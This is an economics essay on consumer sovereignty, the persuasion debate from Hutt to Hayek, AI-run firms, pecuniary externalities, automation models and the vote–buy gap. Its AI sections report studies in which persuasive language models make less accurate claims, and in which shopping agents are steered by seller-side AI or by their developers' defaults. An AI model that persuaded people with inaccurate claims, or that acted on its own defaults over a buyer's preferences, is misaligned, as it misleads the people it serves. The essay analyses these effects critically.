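A booking service that decides which therapists to show a client first also influences which therapist she ends up wanting. Market outcomes are easier to defend if buyers' wants are their own and firms only respond to them. If AI systems can shape people's wants or choose for them, a client's move from a human-run practice to an AI-run one is weaker evidence that she preferred the AI-run one.

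### Hutt's case for the buyer

Consumer sovereignty is the idea that buyers' wants decide what firms produce, and should decide it. The economist William Hutt popularised the phrase in *Economists and the Public* (1936). He called the consumer sovereign as long as people had not given the state the power they exercise by buying or refusing to buy. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016) reprints a short version: "As a 'consumer', each directs. As a 'producer', each obeys." The accountancy partners, for example, obey their clients as producers but direct their baker and their builder as consumers.

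Hutt's main concern was power. Desmarais-Tremblay explains in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty* that Hutt wanted buyers as a whole to have the final say over production, because market pressure is impersonal and impartial and so should cause little resentment. On this view, an accountant whose practice closes has lost out because many clients made separate choices, rather than because an official or a committee of rival accountants ruled against her. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, concludes that Hutt cared more about social and political stability than about efficiency.

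He wrote that other people mould buyers' tastes, complained about the "appalling taste of today" and doubted that persuasive advertising did society much good. But he thought a free society had to tolerate tastes it could not approve of. He also didn't think existing markets gave buyers equal influence. According to Fellner and Spash (2014), in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought*, he wanted public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes to make that influence more equal.

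Critics complained that Hutt had ignored what producers want. He replied in a 1940 article that a producer who values something for its own sake is acting as a consumer. By this reasoning, partners who accept a lower income to keep making the decisions are buying control of their working lives, but a producer who holds back output to raise the price is defying buyers.

The economist Murray Rothbard attacked this distinction in a passage the Mises Institute published online as *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty*, arguing that someone who works less and earns more may want both the leisure and the money, and that nobody else can separate the motives. He also objected, rightly, to the word "sovereignty", since buyers cannot force anyone to produce anything. The partners may ignore their clients' wishes for as long as they can afford to, but "obeys" fairly describes their position once they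 have only 170 clients left.

### Galbraith's two arguments

John Kenneth Galbraith, a Harvard economist, argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that production in rich countries increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. He called this the dependence effect. It works passively, when people want what they see their neighbours have, and deliberately, through advertising and salesmanship. Galbraith imagined a man attacked every morning by demons that fill him with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. Supplying the shirts would be kind, but less obviously so if the shirtmaker had sent the demons. Galbraith concluded that wants of this kind cannot be urgent, and that rich societies should spend less on private goods and more on public services.

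In *The New Industrial State* (1967), Galbraith turned to whether buyers or firms decide what gets made. In what he called the accepted sequence, buyers express their wants through the market and firms respond. In the revised sequence, large firms decide what to make and then manage demand so that people buy it. He thought modern technology forced them to do this, because they had to commit so much money so early that they could not just hope buyers would turn up. Ford, for example, spent three and a half years and about $60 million preparing the Mustang. Galbraith accepted that small firms still followed the accepted sequence and that large ones sometimes failed, as Ford had with the Edsel a few years before the Mustang.

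Galbraith's 1967 argument is a greater threat to Hutt's position than the dependence effect. Hutt had already conceded that other people shape tastes, so the dependence effect added little. But if large firms can decide what people will want, power does not lie with buyers at all.

### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek answered the earlier book in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agrees that people learn most of their wants from others, and counts only food, shelter and sex as innate. But he argues that if learned wants did not matter, no one's wish to read a novel would matter, since nobody wanted novels before writers produced them. Schools also try to create a taste for literature, and nobody thinks this makes the taste worthless.

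Hayek also finds an ambiguity in Galbraith's claim that wants "depend on" production or are its "fruits", which suggests that producers determine wants without quite saying so. Producers together help shape the surroundings in which people learn what they like. But each producer competes with all the others, so none can decide what a particular buyer will want. Even someone who heard from only one producer would soon learn more from other people's example.

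Hayek shows that a want can be learned and still be important, but his examples show only that some wants created by producers are valuable. DiLorenzo (2025), in *Hayek for the 21st Century*, therefore overstates the result by calling it a complete demolition of Galbraith's system. A woman who learned to love Jane Austen at school is usually glad that she did, but a man whom adverts have made ashamed of his teeth might prefer never to have had the worry. His buying whitening paste does not show whether the adverts left him better off. Galbraith is right that a firm cannot prove its worth by meeting a want that it created and that the buyer would rather not have.

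Hayek's second argument depends on facts about persuasion. He admits that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could determine what consumers want. He thinks producers plainly can't do this, but he offers no measurements.

### How much television advertising sells

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands of packaged goods in American shops. Companies advertise more when they expect to sell more, so simply comparing adverts with sales would exaggerate the effect of advertising. They instead compared shops on either side of the borders between television markets, where similar people saw different amounts of advertising.

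Doubling advertising raised the median brand's sales by only about 1 per cent, and most of the estimates were too small to tell apart from zero. More than 80 per cent of the brands lost money on their last dollar of advertising, and only about a third earned more from all their television advertising than it cost.

If the AI-run accountancy practice got the same response, doubling its advertising would raise its client count from 300 to 303, and the three new clients would be worth £1,500 a year after the cost of serving them. A firm with that little influence over buyers could not plan its output first and create the demand afterwards. The estimates are therefore strong evidence against the revised sequence for soap and breakfast cereal, the kind of goods whose advertising people most often suspect of inventing wants.

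These results are weaker evidence against the dependence effect. Most of the brands were familiar, and an advert may do more for a product that nobody has heard of. A comparison between neighbouring counties also cannot show what a lifetime of adverts does to everyone, such as whether it makes people value possessions more than free time or good parks.

Persuasion can be stronger when it reaches one person at a time. For *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues worked with a South African lender that varied its letters to past borrowers. Some details unrelated to the loan's terms, such as a photograph of an attractive woman, raised demand by about as much as cutting the interest rate by 25%.

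### Persuasion by AI

An AI system can talk to every potential customer and answer objections for as long as the customer will listen. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and figures, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

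*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and co-authors, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money. Because people gave money, the second result is more relevant to shopping than a change of opinion in a survey would be.

However, a donor never finds out whether the gift was good value to her, but someone who buys coffee on bad advice can taste it and switch brands. AI persuasion should therefore last longest where buyers cannot check quality, as with accounts, pensions or medical treatment. People can also refuse to listen. Participants in the 2025 experiments had agreed to a conversation, while customers in the telephone sales experiment became curt once they knew the caller was a chatbot.

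Persuasive AI favours firms that are willing to use it, not AI-run firms as such, because the partners could rent the same sales agent and go on setting their own fees. If the most persuasive systems are also the least accurate, an owner who insists on honesty will lose some sales to one who doesn't. Hayek's point about competition still applies when several such systems contradict one another, but it is weaker if most buyers ask a single assistant for advice.

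### Agents that do the shopping

Many buyers may soon let an AI agent choose for them. In theory this protects them from salesmanship, since an agent can compare a thousand offers without getting tired or flattered. In *The Coasean Singularity* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to spread first where people already pay human go-betweens, such as estate agents and headhunters.

AI shopping agents have weaknesses of their own. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had AI models buy from a mock online shop while varying the order, prices and labels of the products. The models generally preferred lower prices and better ratings, as people do, but they also favoured certain positions on the page, which differed between models. They were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose those endorsed by the platform.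 Another AI system, working for the seller, could win a product a much larger share of purchases by making small changes to its description.

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues gave language models pairs of descriptions of consumer products, scientific papers and films. In each pair, a person had written one description and an AI system the other. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did, so better writing probably doesn't explain the whole preference. But the study had few human judges, and the models are now old.

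This bias concerns the description, not the product or its maker. A potter can remove most of her disadvantage by having an AI system write her listing while she stays in charge of the pots. Neither study tested whether agents prefer AI-run firms when the product and wording are the same. An experimenter could test this by changing only a line about who runs the firm.

The effect of such biases on whole markets depends on whether they cancel out. Hadfield and Koh argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that prices still reflect what people want if there are many buyers and their agents' mistakes are independent and average zero. If the agents share a bias, or someone manipulates them, prices can stop reflecting what people want.

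Suppose that 180 of the accountancy partners' clients would pay a premium of at least £300, the difference in fees, to have people prepare their accounts, and that 30 of those would pay less than £400. If the agents misjudge each client's premium at random, some of the 180 will move by mistake and other clients will stay by mistake, so the total may hardly change. If all the agents run on one model that underrates every premium by £100, all 30 will move. The partners will be left with 150 clients, 17 fewer than they need, and the practice will close although 180 clients preferred it at its full price.

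Hayek expected the example of other people to correct a one-sided influence. Their example could not do that here if the client's friends used the same agent, because she would see them all moving to the AI-run practice and take that as a recommendation.

Agents' mistakes can also help buyers. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' distorted choices make sellers cut prices, which can leave buyers better off despite the mistakes. Human-run firms with thin margins would gain nothing from this.

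### When a delegated purchase expresses a preference

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. When an agent makes the purchase, the choice also reflects what the agent knew and whom it served, so the inference has to account for both. Shahidi and colleagues write that buyers will want agents that are capable, know their preferences and act on them faithfully.

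An agent may misunderstand what a buyer says she wants, a problem that Shahidi and colleagues expect to shrink as models improve. The buyer may also not have told it everything she wants, because the list would be too long or because she has never thought about some of it. A better model may not solve this.

In one experiment, people wrote a few sentences about the online tasks they liked, and a language model ranked new tasks for them. One participant liked puzzles and refused to record audio. A model could reasonably guess that he would also refuse to record video, and a choice based on that guess would still express his preference. A request like "find me a qualified accountant for under £1,000" gives a model less basis for guessing whether the client minds AI making a practice's decisions. An agent that sends her to an AI-run practice charging £600 has acted on her wish to save money,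 but it has settled the question of AI management with a default that its developer may have chosen.

A useful test is whether a different preference would have produced a different purchase. If the client would have paid £350 extra for the partners, but the agent would have picked the £600 practice anyway, the purchase is not evidence that she preferred it. The agent could find out by telling her that the cheaper practice is AI-run and asking whether she minds. Buyers don't need to be asked about every purchase. Someone who tells an agent to reorder the cheapest printer paper has made a real choice not to think about paper, and can change the instruction at any time.

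An agent that asks a buyer questions can lead her to an answer. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a house-hunting assistant that notices a buyer's liking for parks and large windows before she does. Hayek would see nothing wrong with learning a taste from an assistant, any more than from a teacher. But teachers seldom earn a commission on the novels they recommend. If a builder were paying the assistant, the buyer could not tell whether it had discovered her taste or given her a new one. She would need to know who pays the assistant and be able to replace it with one that builders don't pay.

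Even a faithful agent will represent some wants badly. Hadfield and Koh describe Annie Liang's model, in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. When many traits matter, even small errors in the clones make searching an unlimited number of them worse than meeting just two people in person. Buyers can easily write down the price and delivery date they want, but not their reasons for trusting a particular accountant. Human-run firms that depend on such trust would therefore do better with clients who still choose for themselves.

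## When losses caused through prices are a market failure

Clients who choose for themselves can still cause losses to other people. When a client leaves the accountancy partners for an AI-run practice, she saves £300 and the partners lose her fee, although they had no say in her decision. Economists call an effect on people outside a transaction an externality. Most economists see factory smoke, the usual example, as a good reason for a tax or a rule. They see less reason to intervene over the partners' loss, because it comes only through a competitor's price.

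### Smoke and prices

Jacob Viner distinguished technological from pecuniary externalities in 1931. A technological externality directly changes what someone else can produce or enjoy. If an AI-run brewery dirties a river, a brewery downstream has to spend more to make the same beer. A pecuniary externality affects others only through prices. If the AI-run brewery sells cheaper beer, the other brewery can still make as much beer at the same cost, but earns less from it.

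Tibor Scitovsky's 1954 paper on the subject began by calling external economies "one of the most elusive" concepts in economics, according to Lagueux's *Learning from the debate on externalities*. *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982) credits Scitovsky with showing that pecuniary externalities do not stop a competitive market from being efficient. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, an article on Libertarianism.org, draws the policy lesson that harm to a bystander does not by itself show a market failure.

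For example, ten translators together supply 100 pages a day at £10 a page, and each could earn £7 in other work in the time a page takes. Then AI-run firms offer translations at £6 a page, which just covers their costs. The translators leave the trade, and buyers order 120 pages a day.

Buyers save £4 on each of the first 100 pages, or £400. The 20 extra pages are worth between £6 and £10 each to the people who order them, so those buyers gain about £2 a page, or £40. The translators lose £3 on each of their 100 pages, or £300. Buyers gain £440 in total, so the net gain is £140.

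The buyers' gain includes £300 that translators used to receive, which only changes hands. The other £140 is a net gain: £100 from producing the first 100 pages with £600 of computing and other inputs instead of translators' time worth £700 elsewhere, and £40 from the extra pages. If the old price had been £12, the translators would have lost £200 more and buyers would have gained at least £200 more, so the higher price would not have made the change wasteful.

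### Winners who could pay but need not

In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging such changes by whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The translation example passes this test because the buyers could pay the translators £300 and still keep £140, though the test does not require them to pay anything.

Actually paying the £300 would use up some of the gain. If the government raised the money by taxing translations, the tax would have to be about £2.84 a page. The price would then be £8.84, and buyers would order 106 pages and still be £120 better off than when people did the work. The other £20 of the gain would be lost because the tax would discourage purchases worth more than they cost to produce.

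The government also has to know how much each translator lost. If it cannot find out, it could pay everyone £4 a page, the most anyone can lose if they are free to keep selling at £6. That would take £400 a day, and the £4 a page tax needed to raise it would push the price back to £10. Buyers would gain nothing, while translators who could earn £7 elsewhere would end up £1 a page richer than before. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, write that one of the most telling criticisms of the usual compensation tests is that they ignore what governments can know.

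### When gains and losses stop cancelling

Greenwald and Stiglitz also explain why price effects normally cancel. When a price falls, the seller loses exactly what the buyer saves on the same goods, and small changes in what people buy or make cause no further loss. This argument holds only if prices reflect real costs.

Wages that are slow to fall can mislead in this way. A translator whose time is worth only £5 a page elsewhere should stay and sell at £6, accepting lower pay as most hand weavers did, since they had few other trades to enter. But if an agency has promised its staff £8 a page and closes instead of cutting their pay, they move to work worth £5. The staff then lose £3 a page and the agency loses the £2 a page it kept. On 100 pages, they lose £500 between them and buyers gain only £440, so the change wastes £60. At these prices, the change is worthwhile only if displaced people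 can earn at least £5.60 a page elsewhere.

Income tax can have the same effect. A translator who values the free time she gives up to translate a page at £5, and pays 30 per cent tax, must charge at least £7.14 to make the work worthwhile. An AI-run firm charging £6 replaces her, although her real cost is £1 less than the firm's price.

Market power is a separate problem. Suppose one AI-run firm buys the others after the human translators have left the market, and demand still falls by five pages for each £1 added to the price per page. The firm makes the most profit by charging £18 a page and selling 60 pages. Compared with when humans did the translating, its owners gain £720, buyers lose £640 and translators lose £300, a net loss of £220. Translators would return at £18 a page, so the firm can charge that much only if they have lost their skills or something else keeps them out.

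Lee and Zeckhauser give an example in which people who cannot buy insurance put too much into protecting themselves against bad years. Two groups make different goods, and chance decides which group has a good year. Everyone decides in advance how much to prepare for a good year and how much for a bad one. If the first group prepared more for its good year, its goods would be cheaper just when the second group was poor, and the second group could do the same in return. But no single producer can move the price, so nobody takes this benefit into account.

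Everyone in the example would be slightly better off taking more risk, with average satisfaction rising from 1.2091 to 1.2106. In a second example, everyone would gain by taking less risk. People cannot insure their earning ability, so a student who trained as a translator in 2015 could not buy a policy that would pay out if they lost work to AI. This doesn't establish whether too many or too few people trained.

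Workers also often lack access to credit. A translator who could earn £9 a page after a year's retraining may be unable to borrow the money for it, because a bank can't take her future earnings as security. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi showed in 2025 that firms automate too much when displaced workers can't borrow while they change jobs.

Greenwald and Stiglitz reach a far more general result. They find that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, which they say is true of practically every economy, there are almost always taxes or subsidies that could make everyone better off. But the result does not establish whether to tax AI-run firms or subsidise them. In one of their cases, employers hire from a pool of applicants whose quality they cannot judge individually, so anything that improves the pool benefits employers who did nothing to improve it. By that reasoning,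 if a well-run agency closed, it could help other employers by adding good applicants to the pool. They also leave aside whether a real government would choose the right tax.

### How *The AI Layoff Trap* works

In a March 2026 paper, Falk and Tsoukalas describe a pecuniary effect that they believe harms nearly everyone. Their argument can be illustrated with a sector of identical firms, each with 100 tasks that people do for £100 a task. An AI system does a task for £30, which saves £70. Some tasks are harder to convert to AI than others, so the 35th costs £35 to convert and the 70th costs £70.

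A worker who loses his job recovers £30 of his £100 income through other work or benefits, and he spends half his income on the sector's goods. Each replaced worker therefore costs the sector £35 in sales. The sector's N firms share this loss equally, so the firm that replaced him bears only £35/N but keeps the whole £70.

Each firm automates until the next task would cost more to convert than the firm itself gains. In symbols, the shares of tasks automated are

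each firm's choice = (s − ℓ/N) / k

best for all the firms together = (s − ℓ) / k

where s is the saving per task, ℓ is the loss of sales per replaced worker and k sets how fast conversion costs rise. With s at 70, ℓ at 35 and k at 100, the results are:

| Number of firms | Tasks each firm automates | Change in its profit | Income of its 100 original workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | +£613 | £7,550 |
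| 2 | 52.5 | +£459 | £6,325 |
| 7 | 65 | +£163 | £5,450 |
| Very many | 70 | £0 | £5,100 |

A single firm bears the whole loss of sales, so it chooses the rate that is best for the sector's profits. When very many firms compete, they automate twice as much. Each firm saves £4,900, spends £2,450 on conversion and loses £2,450 in sales. Its profit is the same as before AI, but its workers have lost nearly half their income.

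Firms that foresee these losses still automate. A firm that holds back loses the same sales when its rivals lay people off, and it also gives up its own saving. An agreement to hold back would fail for the same reason. Falk and Tsoukalas show that a tax on profits would not help either, because a firm that keeps 80 per cent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. They propose a tax on each automated task, which would be £35 here if there were very many firms.

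The trap can arise without AI-run firms, since the owners in the model could be making every decision themselves. But AI-run firms would face the same incentives and would also save the managers' pay.

### Whether the trap is a market failure

Output in the model never changes, so the firms sell the same goods for less money. Buyers who have kept their incomes get more for each pound, but the calculation leaves out this gain. In a version where AI also raises output, Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates what buyers gain. The rate they call best is the one a monopolist would choose, and economists do not usually treat a monopolist's choice as efficient. The loss of sales is therefore a pecuniary externality, and on its own it shows that owners and workers lose, but not that society as a whole does.

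The example may still involve waste, but for a different reason. If a replaced worker earns his £30 in another job, and his free time is worth nothing to him, the firm spends £30 on AI, plus conversion costs, to free someone whose time is worth £30. The firm gains only because it was paying him £100. As with the translators, a wage that does not fall makes people look more expensive than they are. Falling wages make automation less attractive in the model too, though Falk and Tsoukalas point out that workers then suffer through low pay instead of lost jobs.

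The size of the trap also depends on whose spending is lost. No trade sells half its output to its own staff. If accountants spent 1 per cent of their income on accounts, each replaced accountant would cost the trade 70 pence in sales, and firms would automate 70 tasks when about 69 would be best for them. The £35 figure makes sense only if "the sector" is most of the economy. But the basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector, which is implausible if the sector is a whole economy.

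Each automated task moves £70 from a worker to an owner, before conversion costs. If owners spent half of it on the sector's goods, as workers do, sales would not fall. Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that owners spend a smaller share of extra income than workers, so part of the loss would probably remain. Owners' spending also could not make up for the sales lost when AI saves little. If an AI system cost £80 a task, each replacement would save £20 but still remove £35 of sales. With no conversion costs, competing firms would automate everything and each end up £1,500 worse off.

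Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models owners' spending in more detail. Here, gains in demand elsewhere offset most of the loss to exposed workers, but owners spend less of the profits from AI when a few people hold most of the shares. This is also a model, so it doesn't show how much owners really spend.

Re-employment matters as much. If replaced workers recovered 80 per cent of their pay instead of 30, competing firms would automate 70 tasks, while 60 would be best for all the firms together. If workers recovered all their pay, the two numbers would be equal, and if they found better-paid work, firms would automate too little. Past studies found large and lasting losses among displaced workers, which supports the predicted direction of the effect. But Falk and Tsoukalas say the effect may be too small to detect if new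 jobs keep pace.

### Critics and a rival model

Much of the published criticism concerns an earlier essay by Citrini Research, which Falk and Tsoukalas cite. The essay imagines layoffs and falling demand reinforcing each other without limit. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replies that falling prices would slow this process, because people buy more as things get cheaper. MacDonell, a commentator quoted by Finviz, argues that profits from AI must go to someone who will probably spend or invest them.

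Both points apply in part to the later paper. Prices do fall in the model, and all the output sells, so the model does not describe an economic collapse. Raw Story's *Economist flags 'hard proof' of imminent economic collapse* reports that the economist Chris Blattman called the paper "hard proof" of coming disaster. That goes well beyond the paper's claim to have identified "a structural vulnerability".

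The writer Scott Santens, who campaigns for a universal basic income (UBI), criticises the paper in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*. A UBI is a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In the model it adds the same sum to spending however many people firms replace, so it cannot affect firms' decisions. Santens objects that this assumes the conclusion. He thinks people with a secure income could retrain or wait for a better job, which would raise the share of lost pay they recover and so reduce the trap. Falk and Tsoukalas do warn that their result should not be read as a judgement on every basic income.

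Santens cites research on Alaska's yearly payment to residents, which found no effect on overall employment and a small rise in part-time work. This is evidence that the payment didn't make people stop working, but not that it helped laid-off workers find better jobs. His stronger point is that the harm comes from the rule that people need a job to have an income. He would tax automation to pay for a basic income, without trying to slow automation down.

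*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models firms whose staff earn them more from each extra customer than AI would, but must be paid even when customers are few. Suppose a firm has £261 of sales for every £100 of payroll, the ratio in American professional services. Its staff add £15 of margin to every £100 of sales, and AI could save it £37.50 of the payroll. If other firms keep their staff, the extra margin is worth about £39, more than AI would save, so the firm keeps its staff too. If other firms automate, local workers spend less and the firm's sales fall to about £238. The extra margin is then worth less than £36, so the firm automates too.

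Either outcome can therefore sustain itself, and firms' expectations of one another can determine which one occurs. Scitovsky had made a related exception for large investments, whose profits may depend on other investments that nobody has yet made. A temporary subsidy could move firms to the better outcome, whereas correcting the trap in Falk and Tsoukalas's model would require a tax for as long as displaced workers have not recovered their lost income.

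Expectations matter only within a narrow range. With these figures, it covers AI that can replace between 36 and 39 per cent of the payroll, and it narrows further if wages fall when firms automate. The margin is only an illustration. Banerjee and Wang also count buyers' gains and conclude that no correction is needed where automation produces the larger total surplus for the local economy.

They assume that owners and AI suppliers live elsewhere and spend their income there. This is more plausible for a city than for a country, and it answers the objection that owners must spend their profits somewhere. The problem would disappear if workers quickly found new jobs in the city, but those who moved away to find jobs would take their spending with them.

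### Objections that need no market failure

Suppose none of these failures affects the translators. They can change jobs and borrow, they had the chance to insure themselves, and the AI-run firms compete. The change still produces £140 a day, and people can still object to who gets it.

Each of the ten translators loses £30 a day from an income of £100. If the buyers order one page each, 100 of them gain £4 and the other 20 gain about £2. On these figures, someone who thinks a pound matters at least 1.47 times as much to a translator as to a buyer can reject the change. A defender of the change can reply that many of the buyers may be poorer than the translators, and that buyers had been paying the extra £3 a page.

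The defender can also say that a person who loses in one trade gains as a buyer in all the others. That is a good reply if the losses fall on different people each time. But if AI-run firms enter many trades within a few years, a translator who expects to earn £7 a page elsewhere may find that pay for that work has fallen too. People who live by their work would then lose repeatedly, while people with capital would mostly gain as buyers.

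People can still object to losing status or power even when nobody loses income. Suppose a translator earned £100 a day running her own agency and now earns the same in a firm where an AI system assigns her work. If she would have given up £10 a day to stay in charge, the compensation test can count that as a loss, provided someone asks her how much she would have given up. But paying her £10 a day would not restore her standing among people who knew her as an employer, and she could not use the money to run an agency again if AI-run firms had replaced human-run ones everywhere.

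Compensation also changes whom a displaced translator depends on. Her clients paid her £100 a day because they needed translations, and if one left she could look for another. If the government pays her £30 a day instead, she depends on one payer that does not need her work and can stop paying after an election.

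## What people buy and what they vote for

People can object to the loss of their town's human-run firms even if they caused it by shopping elsewhere. One explanation is that people have one set of preferences as buyers and another as citizens, based on what they want for society as a whole. If so, their purchases don't reflect everything they care about. The opposing view is that people who miss a shop but would not pay to keep it did not value it much.

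### Consumers and citizens

In 1981 the philosopher Mark Sagoff described asking his students about Mineral King, a wild valley in California where Disney planned to build a ski resort. Few of them wanted to visit the valley as it was, and they said they would happily visit the resort, yet nearly all of them thought the government should not let Disney build it. Sagoff thought these answers were consistent, because the students were describing what they wanted when they talked about holidays and giving an opinion about what the country ought to do when they talked about the valley. Such opinions rest on reasons that other people can dispute. Adding up what everyone would pay for each outcome would therefore not show which opinion is right, just as asking jurors what they would pay for a conviction would not show whether the defendant is guilty.

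The economist Kenneth Arrow had drawn a similar distinction in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). A person's "tastes" rank outcomes by her own consumption, while her "values" also reflect her standards of fairness. In Arrow's version she has one complete ranking, and the market responds only to the part that concerns her own consumption.

The Norwegian economist Karine Nyborg showed in 2000 how this makes surveys harder to interpret. If a woman says she would pay $50 to save a forest, she may mean that the forest is worth $50 to her or that she thinks each person should contribute $50. A researcher who doesn't know which meaning people had in mind can't interpret the sum of their answers.

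The usual reply is that people give up almost nothing by voting for a costly law. Suppose a law would cost each household $200 a year, and a voter has a one in a million chance of deciding the result. On average, voting for the law costs her a fiftieth of a cent, so she can vote for whatever makes her feel generous. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky called this expressive voting in 1993 and compared it to cheering for a team. A shopper who pays $200 extra loses the full $200, so her choice shows what she will give up.

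A single voter has little influence over the law, which is a good reason to distrust votes as a measure of what people would pay. But a single shopper has about as little influence over whether a firm survives, so her purchase is an equally poor measure of what she would pay to keep it open.

### The tyranny of small decisions

Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, wrote about this problem in 1966 after the town lost its passenger trains. The railway had been the only reliable way to travel in bad weather. On fine days people sensibly drove, flew or took the bus, and the railway lost their fares. Kahn accepted that the fares had not covered the railway's costs, but nobody had asked travellers whether they would pay something to have a train available when it snowed. He called this "the tyranny of small decisions" because many small choices had settled a large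 question that no one had considered.

In the 1960s Amartya Sen analysed a similar problem in saving, which he called the isolation paradox. A man who expects to die within twenty years can give up one unit of consumption now so that people alive after his death gain three. He refuses, but he might agree if his sacrifice would make others save too, because he would give up the same amount and future people would gain much more. He may therefore vote for a law that makes everyone save, although he would not save alone.

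Sen distinguished the isolation paradox from an assurance problem, in which each person will do her part if she is confident that others will do theirs. If the accountancy partners' clients faced an assurance problem, one public meeting might be enough to keep the partners in business. In the isolation paradox, each client would leave even if she knew that all the others were staying, so a meeting would not be enough.

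Suppose a town has 1,000 households, and each can save $200 a year by buying from AI-run firms. Each also values having human-run firms in the town at $300 a year. If human-run firms disappear in proportion to the number of households that switch, one household's switch removes a thousandth of them, a loss that household values at 30 cents a year. It saves $200, so it switches, and so do all the others. Each household ends up $100 a year worse off.

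| | Each values human-run firms at $300 | Each values them at $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from switching alone | $199.70 | $199.90 |
| Gain if everyone switches | −$100 | +$100 |
| Vote on a rule that keeps everyone with human-run firms | For | Against |

If the households value human-run firms at only $100, they all switch and are glad they did. Someone who saw only the purchases could not tell the two towns apart. A household would refuse to switch because of its own effect on human-run firms only if it valued those firms at more than $200,000 a year.

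Each household's switch takes away something the other 999 value directly, worth about $300 to them in total. This loss does not come through prices, as the translators' lost income does, so most economists would treat it like pollution from a factory.

A majority vote can also pass a rule that produces a net loss or reject one that would produce a net gain. Suppose the rule costs each household $200, and 600 households value human-run firms at $300 while the other 400 do not care. The rule passes by 600 to 400, but the majority gains $60,000 and the minority loses $80,000. If instead 400 households valued human-run firms at $600 and 600 did not care, the rule would fail, although it would have produced a net gain of $40,000.

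### The vote–buy gap on eggs

The best real-world evidence of people voting against their own purchases comes from California's 2008 vote to ban small cages for laying hens. Lusk reports in *Why don't people vote like they shop?* that 63 per cent of voters chose the ban, when 90 to 95 per cent of the eggs Californians bought came from such cages. Economists call this difference the vote–buy gap.

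California voted again in 2018, on Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens altogether. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) matched the results in 18,837 voting precincts with shop sales. The ban won 62 per cent of the vote, but only 15 per cent of the eggs sold that year were cage-free. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more a dozen.

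Their explanation is that a ban eliminates far more caged eggs than one shopper can by switching. In their model, each person buys a dozen eggs and dislikes every dozen that comes from caged hens, whoever buys it. When shopping, she pays the extra $1.37 for cage-free eggs only if one caged dozen bothers her by at least that much. Under a ban she still pays the extra $1.37, but everyone else's caged eggs disappear too. If 1,000 other people buy caged eggs, she supports the ban as long as each dozen bothers her by more than about a seventh of a cent. A person can therefore buy caged eggs and vote to ban them with the same preferences.

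As the model predicts, the gap was wider where cage-free eggs cost more, but the effect was small. A typical difference in price between precincts was associated with a difference of about one percentage point in the gap, compared with about 11 points for a typical difference in the share of voters registered with right-leaning parties. The model also predicts a wider gap in larger groups, but votes from a single state could not test this.

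In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) tested the gap between what people buy and what they vote for, using real food and money. People chose a cookie made with caged eggs, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted, in groups of about five or about fifty, on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for their group, and chose again if the ban passed. In the control condition, about 80 per cent of those who had picked the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it, so the gap does not arise only because vegans vote but don't buy eggs.

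If people vote for bans because a ban changes many purchases, or because one vote hardly matters, the gap between votes and purchases should be wider in groups of fifty than in small groups. Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?* reports that it was wider in the small groups, where each vote had a fair chance of deciding the result. This is evidence against the idea that people vote for bans because they expect their votes not to matter, though even fifty people are far fewer than a state's voters. Clearer labels narrowed the gap, but support for the ban stayed 15 to 20 points above the cage-free cookie's share of purchases. Lusk's remaining explanation is that people apply more public-minded standards when they vote, which is close to Sagoff's view, but he does not find this explanation very satisfying.

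After a ban passed, 22 to 43 per cent of the people who had previously bought a cookie bought nothing, depending on the version of the experiment. A law that protected human-run firms by keeping out AI-run ones could likewise lead some buyers to buy nothing. Farmers fear the same result, because voters require them to produce eggs that shoppers may not buy.

The gap between what people buy and what they vote for does not appear everywhere. Vukina and colleagues cite a Swedish study that found no difference between people's wish to avoid genetically modified food themselves and their wish to ban it. In Michigan in 1976, by contrast, 64 per cent of voters approved compulsory deposits on drinks containers, though returnable containers made up less than 15 per cent of beer purchases.

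Campaigns can change what people buy as well as how they vote. Lusk (2010) found that demand for cage-free eggs in San Francisco and Oakland rose by 180 per cent in the months before the 2008 vote, while demand in Dallas, where there was no vote, barely changed. Part of the apparent gap between how people shop and how they vote may therefore exist because some shoppers have not yet thought about the hens.

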